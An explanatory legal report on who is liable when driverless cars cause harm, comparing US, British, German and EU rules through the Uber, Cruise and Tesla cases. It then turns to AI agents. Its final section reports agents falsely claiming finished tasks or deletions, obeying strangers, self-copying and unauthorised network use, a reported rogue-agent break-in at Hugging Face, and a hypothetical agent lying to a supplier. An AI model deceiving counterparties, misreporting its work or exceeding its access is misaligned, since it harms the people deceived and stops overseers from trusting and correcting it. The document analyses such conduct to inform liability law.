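The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents, found that the system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the system restarted its prediction of where she would go. When it detected that a crash was imminent, it delayed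 braking for a second because Uber had programmed it to wait, to avoid false alarms. Uber had also switched off the car's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving.

The Board concluded that the probable cause was that Vasquez was looking at her phone instead of the road. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks inadequately, supervising its safety drivers poorly and doing too little about people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works.

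In March 2019 the prosecutor reviewing the case announced that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable, but did not explain the reasoning in detail. In 2020 a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Prosecutors had a real case against Vasquez, whose job was to watch the road. But other people had decided how the software would treat pedestrians, when the car would brake and how many employees would ride in it. Uber had cut the crew from two to one several months before the crash. Because those decisions were spread across a company, it would have been harder to prove that any one person had committed a crime. In a case involving a fully driverless taxi, prosecutors could not charge a safety driver because there would be none.

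Uber did lose permission to test. Arizona's governor suspended it within about a week of the crash, well before prosecutors had decided anything.

### What Cruise left out

The authorities punished Cruise for what it told them rather than for how its car drove. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. In August 2023, after its cars had blocked emergency crews and one had collided with a fire engine, the DMV persuaded the company to halve its fleet. The department had no power at the time to order a partial restriction.

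On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise taxi, then fled. The taxi hit her and stopped, then moved again, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise quickly shared a video with regulators and some journalists to show that the human driver had hit the woman first. But Smith notes that the company neither showed nor mentioned the dragging. A law firm that Cruise hired later concluded that staff had tried to play the full video for regulators over a poor internet connection and had not pointed out what regulators might have missed.

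The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for commercial service and driverless testing on 24 October, citing the danger to the public and the misrepresentation. Three authorities also imposed financial penalties.

| Authority | What the penalty was for | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates taxi services | Not giving it the full facts about the crash | $112,500 |
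| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | Incomplete crash reports | $1.5 million |
| Federal prosecutors | Submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation | $500,000 |

The penalties totaled about $2.1 million. General Motors had by then spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, so the penalties alone would hardly have changed its plans. Losing the permits did far more damage. Cruise never regained permission to drive without a human in the car, and in December 2024 General Motors announced that it would stop funding the taxi business. It cited growing competition and the cost of expanding, so the suspension was probably not the only reason.

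Cruise avoided a trial through a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors hold back a charge while a company meets agreed conditions. The charge was possible because it concerned a report the company submitted, which left out the dragging. People at Cruise knew about the dragging at the time, so prosecutors did not have to establish what the software had known or intended. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act gives prosecutors the same advantage, since its main offences for companies concern safety information.

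### Proving that a company had a guilty mind

A legislature can make a company liable for a fine when its driverless car runs a red light, without requiring proof of anyone's state of mind, as it does for human drivers. More serious crimes usually require a guilty mind, such as recklessness, which in much of American law means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk.

Courts also need a rule for when an employee's crime counts as the company's. Under American federal law, a company is generally guilty of a crime that an employee commits at work, at least partly for the company's benefit. For serious crimes, some states require that a senior manager be involved. Either rule can fail to make the company guilty when software makes a mistake that nobody expected.

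In October 2021, a driverless test car owned by Pony.ai hit a road divider and a traffic sign in California. According to a report quoted in the Assembly's paper, tiny rounding errors could make the system wrongly register the car as out of position. The system shut itself off, and the car crashed within two and a half seconds. If someone had been standing by the sign, a prosecutor would have struggled to find anyone who had consciously disregarded that danger. The DMV still took away Pony.ai's permit, and later allowed the company back on the road only with a safety driver.

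Courts could make proof easier by combining what different employees know. In a 1987 case against the Bank of New England, a federal appeals court let the jury treat the bank as knowing everything its employees knew between them, even if no single employee knew it all. At a driverless car company, an engineer might know that the software sometimes misses lane closures while a manager knows that the cars are about to start using freeways, so that together they know enough to see the danger.

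A company that knows of a risk is not always reckless. If its cars drive many millions of miles, it can be almost certain that one of them will eventually kill someone, while an individual driver reasonably expects never to kill anyone. If that statistical knowledge were enough for guilt, the company would be a criminal even if its cars were much safer than human drivers. A prosecutor would need something more specific, such as evidence that managers knew of a particular fault and had no good reason to keep the cars running.

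Repeated incidents help prove that a company knew of a risk. A company that has already recalled its cars for driving into closed lanes can't claim it never imagined they might do so again. It could still say it honestly believed the update had worked. Testing that claim would depend on the company's test results and internal messages, which outsiders rarely see until a court or regulator demands them.

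### Evidence on the company's servers

Police officers see only a small part of what driverless cars do, and regulators have often learned of problems late. According to the Assembly's paper, the DMV found out about stalled taxis only through social media and news reports. After Waymo cars killed a cat and a dog, the department told The Frisc, a San Francisco news site, that the rules at the time did not require the company to file a crash report.

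The 2026 regulations close some of these gaps. Companies must now report crashes whichever type of permit they hold. They must also report each time a human has to move a driverless car stuck in a traffic lane, including how long it was there and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. The DMV can demand further information about violations or risky driving, and can act against a company that doesn't answer.

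Most of this information still comes from the company under investigation. Police officers write notices of noncompliance, but even these normally reach the DMV through the manufacturer. If a manufacturer failed to pass one on, the DMV might not know unless the police force had kept a copy and someone checked it against the DMV's records.

Penalties for lying help only if someone discovers the lie. Smith gives the example of a fatal 2019 crash involving a Tesla with Level 2 driver assistance. For years Tesla insisted it did not have key data about the crash. Then an independent expert recovered the data from a computer in the car, and Tesla acknowledged that it had a copy on its own servers.

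Injured people have fewer powers to obtain data than regulators do. In one San Francisco collision case, the claimant's lawyer told The Frisc that he was still negotiating with Waymo over which of its information could be released in court and which was a trade secret.

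## Who pays the injured when no human was driving

If a self-driving car runs a red light and breaks a cyclist's leg, different rules govern the traffic ticket and her injury claim. The authorities can punish the violation whether or not anyone was hurt, and the cyclist gets none of the fine. To cover her medical bills and lost wages, she has to find someone who is liable to pay damages.

A statute that names an operator for traffic law may leave ordinary law to decide who pays damages. The 2017 Texas law made the owner of the driving system the operator only when judging compliance with traffic and vehicle rules. In Britain, if a self-driving car runs a red light and injures a cyclist, the authorised self-driving entity will face the regulator's penalties, but a separate 2018 statute determines who compensates the cyclist.

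Running the red light can still help the cyclist's claim. In many American states, a driver who breaks a safety rule and injures someone the rule protects is automatically negligent, and in others a jury can treat the violation as evidence of negligence. If the law made a company the driver, as the Uniform Act would, the cyclist could argue that the company broke the rule. In Florida and Texas the driving system is the operator, so it is less clear whose negligence the violation would prove.

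### Britain's insurer and Germany's keeper

Traditional motor insurance covers harm caused by a driver's fault, but the law firm Hogan Lovells points out that a crash involving an automated vehicle is more likely to result from a fault in the vehicle. If nobody using the taxi had done anything wrong, its insurer might owe the cyclist nothing, and she would have to sue a manufacturer.

Parliament dealt with this problem in the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*. If an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself on a road in Great Britain, the insurer must pay for the harm. The cyclist would have to prove that the taxi was driving itself, that it at least partly caused the crash, and what harm she suffered. She would not have to prove that anyone was careless or that the software was defective.

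The 2018 Act covers only vehicles on a list kept by the transport secretary. Authorisation under the 2024 Act will replace that list. If an unlisted trial car hit her, she would need another ground for her claim. The Act also leaves open what it means for a vehicle to "cause" an accident. Causation is clear if the taxi runs a red light. But if the taxi had braked sharply for a plastic bag and she had ridden into the back of it, the insurer could argue that she caused the crash herself.

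If the cyclist was partly to blame, her damages are reduced. English courts usually work out the reduction by comparing both sides' fault, but a car cannot be at fault, so the Act treats the vehicle's behaviour as the insurer's fault. If a judge found her a quarter to blame for riding without lights, she would receive three quarters of her damages. The insurer's liability is capped for property damage but not for her injuries.

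The insurer must pay the cyclist even if the taxi firm had ignored a safety-critical software update. It can then recover the money from the firm as far as the policy allows. But the policy may exclude the insured person's own injuries if she failed to install an update that she knew, or should have known, was safety-critical.

Once the insurer has settled the claim, it can recover from anyone else who was liable to the cyclist, such as the software developer. To do so, it must prove negligence or a defect, just as she would have had to. This moves the hardest part of the case to a company that can afford experts and may see the same fault in several claims. But if proving the fault costs more than the claim is worth, the insurer may raise the taxi firm's premiums instead, and the developer will pay nothing.

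Germany's Road Traffic Act makes the keeper of a vehicle strictly liable for injuries that result from its operation, a rule that is more than a century old. The cyclist would have to show that the taxi injured her and identify its keeper, normally the taxi firm. The keeper can escape liability by proving force majeure, an extraordinary event from outside, but a software error would not normally qualify because it comes from the vehicle itself. As in Britain, the cyclist's own fault can reduce the award.

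The keeper's strict liability for deaths and injuries in a single accident is normally capped at €5 million, but the legislature doubled the cap to €10 million for harm caused by automated driving. A broken leg would cost far less than that, but if a driverless bus hit a crowd, the victims would share the €10 million and would have to prove fault or a product defect to recover more. Keepers generally have to carry liability insurance, and an injured person can claim directly from the insurer.

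### Proving a defect in learned software

American states generally have no equivalent of the British insurer's duty or the German keeper's strict liability. The cyclist could sue the developer and the carmaker for a defective product. *Mind the Gaps* (Sartor, Wyner and Contissa, 2025) distinguishes defects in design, manufacture and warnings. A badly soldered camera in one taxi would be a manufacturing defect. If every taxi in the fleet runs the same software and might make the same mistake, the defect is probably in the design.

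*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) sets out the two tests Florida courts use for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when people use it as intended or in a foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger, and that the product was not reasonably safe without that design.

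The first test looks promising for the cyclist, since people expect a taxi to stop at a red light. But the developer could reply that nobody expects any driver, human or machine, to be perfect. Some courts also restrict the test for complex products. California's Supreme Court held in 1994 that jurors should not use it when they cannot tell from everyday experience how safely a design should perform.

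The risk-utility test is harder to meet with learned software. An expert might find the faulty instruction in a conventional program, but a system trained on examples depends on a huge number of numerical weights and may have no separate instruction about red lights. The expert would have to show that different training data, another sensor or an independent check on traffic signals would have made the taxi stop. The change must also not make the car more dangerous in other situations. The Chamber warns that automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane could make a car brake for things that aren't there and be hit from behind.

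The cost of this evidence can defeat a good claim. Suppose the broken leg is worth $150,000 in damages, but hiring experts to examine the software, the sensor records and the company's tests would cost $200,000. American injury lawyers usually work for a share of the award, so few would take the case.

Some American courts let jurors infer a defect when a product malfunctions in normal use, which can make the claim cheaper to prove. Rabb (2026) reports in *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On* that a Florida appeals court upheld a $103 million award against Ford over a modified Mustang that exploded in 2017.

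### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes defects easier to prove. It expressly counts software as a product, except for free and open-source software developed or supplied outside any commercial activity. It applies to products first marketed or put into service from 9 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", which the Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed to "after 8 December". If the taxi had entered service before then, the 1985 rules would normally apply.

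The cyclist could sue the carmaker, and also the software developer if the software made the car defective. Each can be liable for the whole sum, and they can then dispute their shares between themselves. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, she can also sue the importer. The taxi firm is not liable under the Directive merely for running the car. But a company that builds taxis for its own use counts as their manufacturer, so one that developed, built and ran its own fleet could not avoid liability on the ground that it never sold a car.

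A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider any recall of the product and the effect of its ability to keep learning. If the developer releases better software after the crash, that alone does not prove the earlier version was defective.

Once the cyclist has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, which would help her if the main evidence was a huge file of sensor readings.

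She must still prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but a court must presume that the product was defective in any of these cases:

- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence it should
- the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm
- an obvious malfunction caused the harm during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.

When a driverless taxi runs a red light in normal traffic, it looks like an obvious malfunction, but the developer might argue that low sun on the signal made the circumstances unusual. In Germany, the injured cyclist might also rely on the legal requirement that a driverless vehicle be able to obey traffic rules, though one violation may not prove that the vehicle generally lacks that ability.

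If the injured person proves a defect and her injury is typical of it, the court presumes that the defect caused the injury. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she has to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court then presumes it. This lower standard could help a lot in Germany, where judges normally have to be convinced of a disputed fact. It would help less in countries such as Ireland, where a claimant already has to show only that a fact is more likely than not. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

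Manufacturers can normally escape liability by proving that a defect did not exist when they put the product on the market. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software or updates still under their control, or from their failure to supply an update needed for safety. The defence most relevant to learned software is that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. A developer would therefore still be liable for a defect it missed because it had not looked hard enough. EU countries may remove this defence under certain conditions.

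The remote assistant's bad guidance would not reduce what the manufacturer owes the cyclist, because the Directive does not allow a reduction for a third party's contribution to the harm. Her own fault could reduce the amount. A contract can't limit the manufacturer's liability to her. She has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the harm, the defect and who was responsible. Her right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product reached the market.

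The Directive covers death, personal injury and some damage to property and data. If the cyclist was a courier who used her bicycle only for work, she could claim for her leg and lost earnings but not for the bicycle.

National rules such as German keeper liability continue alongside the Directive, so the German cyclist could take the easier route of claiming from the keeper's insurer. Someone who takes over an injured person's rights can also use the Directive, so the insurer could then rely on the Directive's presumptions in a claim against the manufacturer.

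### Holding a computer to a human driver's standard

The cyclist could also sue for negligence. If the remote assistant had carelessly sent the taxi through the red light, her employer would be vicariously liable, because a human committed the wrong. If the software was the only cause, the cyclist would have to identify something one of the companies did carelessly, such as releasing the software with too little testing. Under California's AB 316, the developer can still defend itself by showing that it took reasonable care, even though the car did something that would be negligent in a human driver.

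William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed a way round this in *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023). They would treat the driving system as a "computer driver" that owes other road users the same duty of care as a human driver. If the computer driver breached that duty, the manufacturer would be liable.

A court would then compare what the taxi did with what a careful human would have done. A careful human would have stopped at the red light, so a witness or a traffic camera might be enough to prove the claim without anyone examining the training data. The manufacturer could still win by showing that a careful human would also have hit the cyclist, for instance because she had shot out from behind a lorry. Sartor and colleagues reach a similar standard, arguing that when a machine replaces a human, people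 reasonably expect it to do the task at least as safely.

Courts already judge drivers mainly by their conduct, which helps answer the objection that software can't be careless. Sartor and colleagues acknowledge that words like "neglect" and "inattention" describe human minds. But in a 1971 English case, a court found a learner driver negligent even though she was doing her best, because the law held her to the standard of a competent driver. The software also doesn't have to be a legal person. The proposal works much like vicarious liability, except that the law would treat the machine's conduct as the wrong for which the company pays.

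A stronger objection is that the human standard may be too low. A taxi with sensors on every side might easily avoid a crash that no human could. If liability depended only on what a human would have done, the manufacturer would owe nothing when its car failed to avoid such a crash. The cyclist would still need product liability for these cases.

A human driver who runs a red light and hits someone must pay, even after twenty years of safe driving. The standard would likewise make a company pay for each mistake, even if its cars crashed much less often than human drivers. Manufacturers might object that this is too strict, but a company with safer cars would also face fewer claims per mile.

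The proposal also does not settle which company counts as the manufacturer when one firm writes the software and another builds the car. A statute would have to name one of them or make both liable.

| Route | Who pays | What the cyclist must prove | What can defeat or reduce the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| British 2018 Act | The taxi's insurer | The taxi was driving itself and at least partly caused the crash | The taxi was not on the official list; she was partly to blame |
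| German keeper liability | The keeper or its insurer | The taxi's operation injured her | Force majeure; her own fault; the cap |
| American product liability | The developer or carmaker | A defect caused the crash | No reasonable alternative design, under one test; her own fault |
| EU Directive | The carmaker, the developer or, in some cases, the importer | A defect caused the crash, with the help of presumptions | Evidence that rebuts them; a defect nobody could have discovered; her own fault |
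| Ordinary negligence | Whichever company was careless | What the company did wrong | Proof that it took reasonable care; her own fault |
| "Computer driver" proposal | The manufacturer | A careful human would have avoided the crash | Proof that a careful human would also have crashed; her own fault |

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

The best-known American verdict about automated driving concerns a car that a human was driving. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, on a two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles per hour there, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it.

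The car went through a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, pushing it into two people. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured. The Tesla had detected the stop sign, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it did not brake or sound a warning.

Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so McGee was legally the driver and had to watch the road, a duty he accepted. But Tesla let drivers switch Autopilot on where its own manual told them not to use the steering feature. The car had recorded 23 "strikeouts" for inattention in the three months he had owned it. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains that a strikeout disabled Autopilot only until the driver shifted into park and back into drive.

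Benavides's estate and Angulo settled separately with McGee and sued Tesla over the car's design and warnings. In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set total compensatory damages at about $129 million, including about $43 million for Tesla's share. It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

It mattered that the victims were bystanders. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that if McGee himself had sued, the same split of fault would have left him with nothing in most states, because he was mostly to blame. The split also reduced what Tesla had to pay the bystanders. Under the new EU Directive, a manufacturer found liable for a defect would owe them full compensation and have to seek a contribution from the driver.

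Tesla (2025) asked the judge to overturn the verdict, arguing that no car in 2019 could have prevented the crash. It said that carmakers would abandon safety features if they had to pay whenever a reckless driver overrode one. The argument has some force against the claim that the car should have braked for a vehicle parked off the road. It is weaker against the claim that Tesla should have kept Autopilot off unsuitable roads, because Tesla had warned against using it there.

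Judge Beth Bloom let the verdict stand in February 2026, holding that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that she had already sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 over crash data that the company had told the claimants did not exist. Tesla appealed. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or, failing that, to reduce the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation, which would lower the total to about $170 million.

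*Benavides* falls outside a company-as-operator rule, which makes the company answer for the driving. In that case, the company answered for a product that a human was using to drive. If a Level 4 taxi had made the same mistake, there would have been no human driver like McGee to bear 67% of the responsibility. That difference could give companies a reason to keep selling systems that need a human supervisor even after the human has little left to do, because they could blame the supervisor for crashes that their software might have prevented.

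Defect claims can also take years. Benavides's estate sued in April 2021 and was still defending the verdict on appeal more than five years later. Lawyers may accept that delay when tens of millions of dollars are at stake, but they probably won't for a smaller claim, such as one over a broken leg.

### Insurance, arbitration and settlements

An injured person who wins in court may not be paid if the defendant lacks the money, a particular risk when a company has put its cars in a subsidiary with few assets. Section 38750 of California's Vehicle Code requires manufacturers of autonomous vehicles to have $5 million in insurance, a bond or proof that they can cover that amount themselves. The amount does not rise with the size of the fleet, so it would leave much less money for each crash if a faulty software update caused fifty of them.

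Texas requires automated vehicles to have the same insurance it requires for other vehicles. For an ordinary car, the minimum is $30,000 for each injured person and $60,000 for everyone injured in one crash. Surgery on a broken leg could use up the $30,000. The minimum for ride-hailing trips is $1 million, which would probably apply if the passenger had booked the taxi through a ride-hailing company. In either state, having insurance doesn't make anyone liable. Unlike an insurer under the British Act, the American insurer can usually refuse to pay until the cyclist shows that the insured company is liable.

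The taxi's passenger may have fewer options than the cyclist. Ride-hailing apps often require customers to accept arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the dispute instead of a court. In 2024 a New Jersey appeals court held that a couple injured in an Uber had to arbitrate their claim because their daughter had accepted the company's terms on her mother's phone while ordering food. The cyclist never agreed to the taxi firm's terms, so she can normally take her case to a jury.

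Most injury claims settle before trial, and Tesla has usually settled fatal Autopilot cases shortly before a jury would hear them. It did so again in September 2026, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), a Chinese news report. The case concerned a Model S that hit a fire engine in California in 2023, killing the driver and seriously injuring his brother. The judge had allowed the plaintiffs to pursue a claim that Tesla misled customers about Autopilot. The settlement terms are confidential.

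Companies running self-driving cars have settled claims out of court. Uber reached an agreement with members of Elaine Herzberg's family within two weeks of her death. Cruise settled with the woman its taxi had dragged, reportedly for between $8 million and $12 million, several times the roughly $2.1 million it paid in penalties. A settlement can pay an injured person years sooner than a trial and appeal. But no court decides whether the software was defective, and if the terms are secret, the next person the software injures may have to start the investigation again.

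## How AI agents differ from driverless cars when a responsible company must be named

A company-as-operator rule suits driverless taxis partly because of seven features of the cars and the firms that run them:

- driving is a bounded activity with an existing rule book
- human drivers provide a standard for comparison
- each car is an identifiable machine with a registration
- the company must get permission before it starts
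- the company keeps control afterwards through updates and remote staff
- the cars record what they do
- insurers can estimate the losses.

How many of these features an AI agent has depends mostly on who builds and runs it. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (Soder, Smakman and colleagues, 2025) draws on Britain's Automated Vehicles Act to argue that responsibility should move from users to developers as agents become more autonomous. That makes sense where the user has no more control than a taxi passenger. But the Act also relies on an official test, a public register and a company that can correct the vehicle, and many agents have none of these.

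### The task and the human standard

The traffic code covers most of what a driverless taxi may do on the road. An AI agent might order stock in the morning and answer customers' complaints in the afternoon. Each task has its own law, but no licensing authority could test the agent on every possible task in advance. Soder and colleagues point out that agents pursue open-ended goals in ways that nobody programmed. A company can reduce the problem by narrowing the task. An agent that may only reorder printer paper from approved suppliers is much easier to test than one that may buy anything from anyone.

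Regulators can compare a driverless car with human drivers by looking at crashes per mile. Waymo publishes its own analysis of its driverless taxis, which had covered 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026. It compares their crashes with police records of crashes involving human drivers in the same areas. Waymo adjusted the human figures for the parts of each city where its taxis drive most, and for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police.

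On these figures, Waymo's taxis were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers. That is 82% lower, or 841 fewer crashes, including those that were someone else's fault. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the reduction would still be about 74%. The human figures leave out freeways, so the comparison is of little use for judging the lane closures that led California to bar Waymo from freeways.

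The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, reached a similar result from an earlier, smaller dataset. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024 and finds 81% fewer injury crashes. IIHS depended on Waymo for the mileage. Other companies must report their crashes but not how far they drive, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

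Comparing an agent that buys goods with human buyers would be much harder than comparing a driverless car's crashes per mile with those of human drivers. A mile has no obvious equivalent, since an analyst could count messages, purchases or pounds spent and get a different rate each time. False statements are also harder to detect than crashes, and a supplier who believes one may never find out. Police records cover human drivers' crashes, but there are none of how often human buyers lie.

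A court could still compare one message with what an honest human buyer would have written, so the human standard may work in a single dispute even if nobody can calculate an average. Soder and colleagues note, however, that the legal meaning of reasonable care is still unsettled for the people who build and use agents.

### Registration, permission, control, records and insurance

Police can identify a car by its number plate, and if the plate is missing, they can still examine the car. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) explains that AI agents are harder to identify because they have no bodies, can copy themselves or disappear, and may already consist of several copies running on different models. The article argues that the law must at least be able to connect each action to a human being behind it. A company that hosts an agent can often make this connection through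 the customer's account, but an agent that nobody hosts may have no such account.

Because driverless taxi firms generally need a permit, a regulator already knows which company to contact if something goes wrong. Most AI agents need no comparable approval, so the search for a responsible company tends to begin after the harm, when each firm has a reason to blame another.

Companies' control after release varies more with AI agents than with driverless cars. Waymo can change the software in every taxi or keep the whole fleet off freeways. A company that runs an agent on its own servers has similar power, and it can suspend the agent without sending anyone to collect a stranded vehicle. A company loses that power if customers run the software themselves.

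Agents can produce good records because much of what they do is text, but their own reports of their actions are poor evidence. For *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make a group of agents with email accounts and the ability to run programs misbehave. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the computer showed that it had not. Some agents claimed to have deleted confidential information that was still accessible. A company therefore has to record an agent's actions as well as the agent's summary of them.

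Outsiders often cannot tell whether it does. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 leading agents, found that most developers publish little about safety or how they evaluate their products.

Insurers have decades of data on road accidents, and Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, has collaborated on Waymo's safety research, according to Quartz (2026). An insurer would have few past claims to help it price coverage for an AI purchasing agent. A crash also usually hurts only the people nearby, while a purchasing agent could send the same false statement to thousands of suppliers in an hour.

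### A purchasing agent that deceives a supplier

Suppose a retailer uses an AI agent to negotiate the purchase of 10,000 winter coats. A start-up built the agent on a model that an AI laboratory trained and runs on its own servers. The supplier asks for £50 a coat. The agent falsely replies that a rival has offered the same coat for £40, and the supplier agrees to £42. The lie costs the supplier £80,000. Nobody at the retailer, the start-up or the laboratory told the agent to lie, and nobody read the message before it was sent.

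Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, describes a comparable business whose founder leaves a team of agents to work unsupervised. One agent writes glowing forecasts for investors, which might amount to fraudulent misrepresentation, and Kolt notes that it would be difficult to hold the founder vicariously liable.

The supplier would probably sue the retailer, because the retailer made the contract and the agent wrote in its name. Courts have treated a chatbot's statements as those of the company using it. But a different firm may be best able to prevent the next lie, and a claim against the retailer would not put pressure on that firm.

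| | Retailer | Start-up | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it could foresee | That an agent under orders to get a low price might mislead someone | That this agent invents rival offers, if realistic trial negotiations had shown it doing so | That its model sometimes makes false statements, though not that it would be buying coats |
| What it could change | The price target, the instructions and whether an employee approves messages | The agent's standing instructions, its tools and its automatic checks | The model itself, for all its customers |
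| What it could observe | The emails, and whether a rival had really made an offer | The agent's steps, if its contracts let it keep them | The text going into and out of the model |
| What it could stop | Its own use of the agent | The agent at every retailer | The start-up's access to the model |

The information needed to catch the lie was split between the laboratory and the retailer. The laboratory's servers had processed the message, but the laboratory couldn't tell whether the rival offer existed. The retailer could have checked, but its employees weren't reading the messages. The start-up could have dealt with both problems by preventing the agent from citing any offer that wasn't in the retailer's files.

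That makes the start-up the nearest equivalent to Britain's authorised self-driving entity. But the British entity must promise that its vehicles will keep passing a test, and the start-up could not easily promise the same for its agent. If the laboratory replaced the model overnight and the new version invented offers that the old one did not, the start-up's earlier test results would no longer apply. A new company may also be unable to pay for a mistake that its agent repeats at every retailer.

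The retailer also has more influence over the agent than a taxi passenger has over a driverless car, since the passenger chooses a destination but cannot tell the car how to drive. If the purchasing manager had written "say whatever gets us the price", the retailer would share the blame for the lie, but a rule that made the start-up solely responsible would let the retailer escape responsibility. Naming only the retailer would be simple for the supplier, much as Shenzhen's rule about car owners is simple for the police, but the retailer cannot repair the agent.

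### Private users and open-weight models

Suppose the start-up also sells the same agent to the public, and a woman uses it to buy a second-hand sofa. The agent falsely tells the seller that an identical one is on sale nearby for half the price. She asked only for a good deal and saw nothing until the agent told her it had bought the sofa. She has no purchasing department and no realistic chance of negotiating access to the start-up's records. Her position is close to a taxi passenger's, so the argument for moving responsibility to the developer is much stronger than in the retailer's case.

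The case would be different if she had asked the agent to lie. To tell these cases apart, the seller would need to know what she typed, and the start-up probably has the best record of that. If the start-up were responsible whenever the user was innocent, it would have an incentive to look for evidence against its customer.

Now suppose the user runs the agent on her own computer, using free software and an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. The laboratory that trained the model could have tested it for dishonesty before publishing it, but it cannot read her agent's messages, correct her copy or switch it off. There may also be no start-up to name, because volunteers often write the free software that connects such a model to email and other tools.

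That leaves the user, who may have less control than she appears to. The agents that Shapira and colleagues studied ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program for personal agents, and some used an open-weight model. The agents could rewrite their own operating instructions, and some obeyed people who were not their owners. So even if an owner set up her agent sensibly, a stranger could still get it to do something she hadn't intended.

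If the law made the laboratory the operator, it would have to answer for software it could neither monitor nor recall, and it might stop publishing weights. That would hurt some people who choose open-weight models precisely to avoid the developer's control. In July 2026, for example, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, was investigating a break-in. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that safety restrictions on leading models blocked parts of the analysis, so Hugging Face ran a Chinese open-weight model on its own computers. But if the law exempted the laboratory entirely, the person selling the sofa could claim only against another private individual, who might have no insurance for this.

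### Several firms' agents, and agents with no known owner

A purchasing agent may work with other agents. Srinivasan (2026) describes systems in which one agent divides a request among specialised agents, often from different companies, and argues that emerging liability rules assume a single agent.

In the case of the coats, the retailer's purchasing agent might have asked another firm's market research agent what rivals charge. The research agent might have replied that £40 was a likely price, without making clear that this was an estimate, and the purchasing agent might then have told the supplier that a rival had offered £40. Each agent would have made a fairly small mistake, and the two mistakes together would have produced the false statement. Either firm might never see the problem if it tested its own agent alone.

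When two driverless taxis from different companies cause a crash together, investigators can usually establish where each car was and what it did, and the regulator already knows the company behind each one. With AI agents, even the number of participants may be uncertain. Arbel and colleagues imagine a man who lets an AI assistant improve his home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and works with agents from several other firms. Months later, federal investigators tell him that his network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, the services involved deny responsibility, and nobody recognises the agent that approved the connection.

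A court can divide damages among several companies once it knows what each contributed to the harm. A rule that names one operator per agent does not establish those contributions. It could identify several operators for the same harm, and each could plausibly argue that another firm's agent was the real cause. Shapira and colleagues also saw agents pass unsafe practices to one another, so the firm whose agent caused the damage may not be the one whose agent started the practice.

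The supplier would be worse off still if it could not identify the buyer. The agent might write from a disposable email account in the name of a company that doesn't exist, and take delivery at a rented warehouse. The supplier could try to trace the payment, but if that failed, it would have no identifiable company to hold responsible under any rule.

Hugging Face was briefly unable to tell whose AI agent had broken into its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (Hugging Face, 2026) of 16 July attributed the break-in to an "autonomous AI agent system". eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* reports that the company had not determined which model the attackers had used, or even whether it was open-weight. OpenAI announced on 21 July that the models were its own (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*), but a criminal using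 the same methods would have had no reason to come forward.

### When the developer runs the agent

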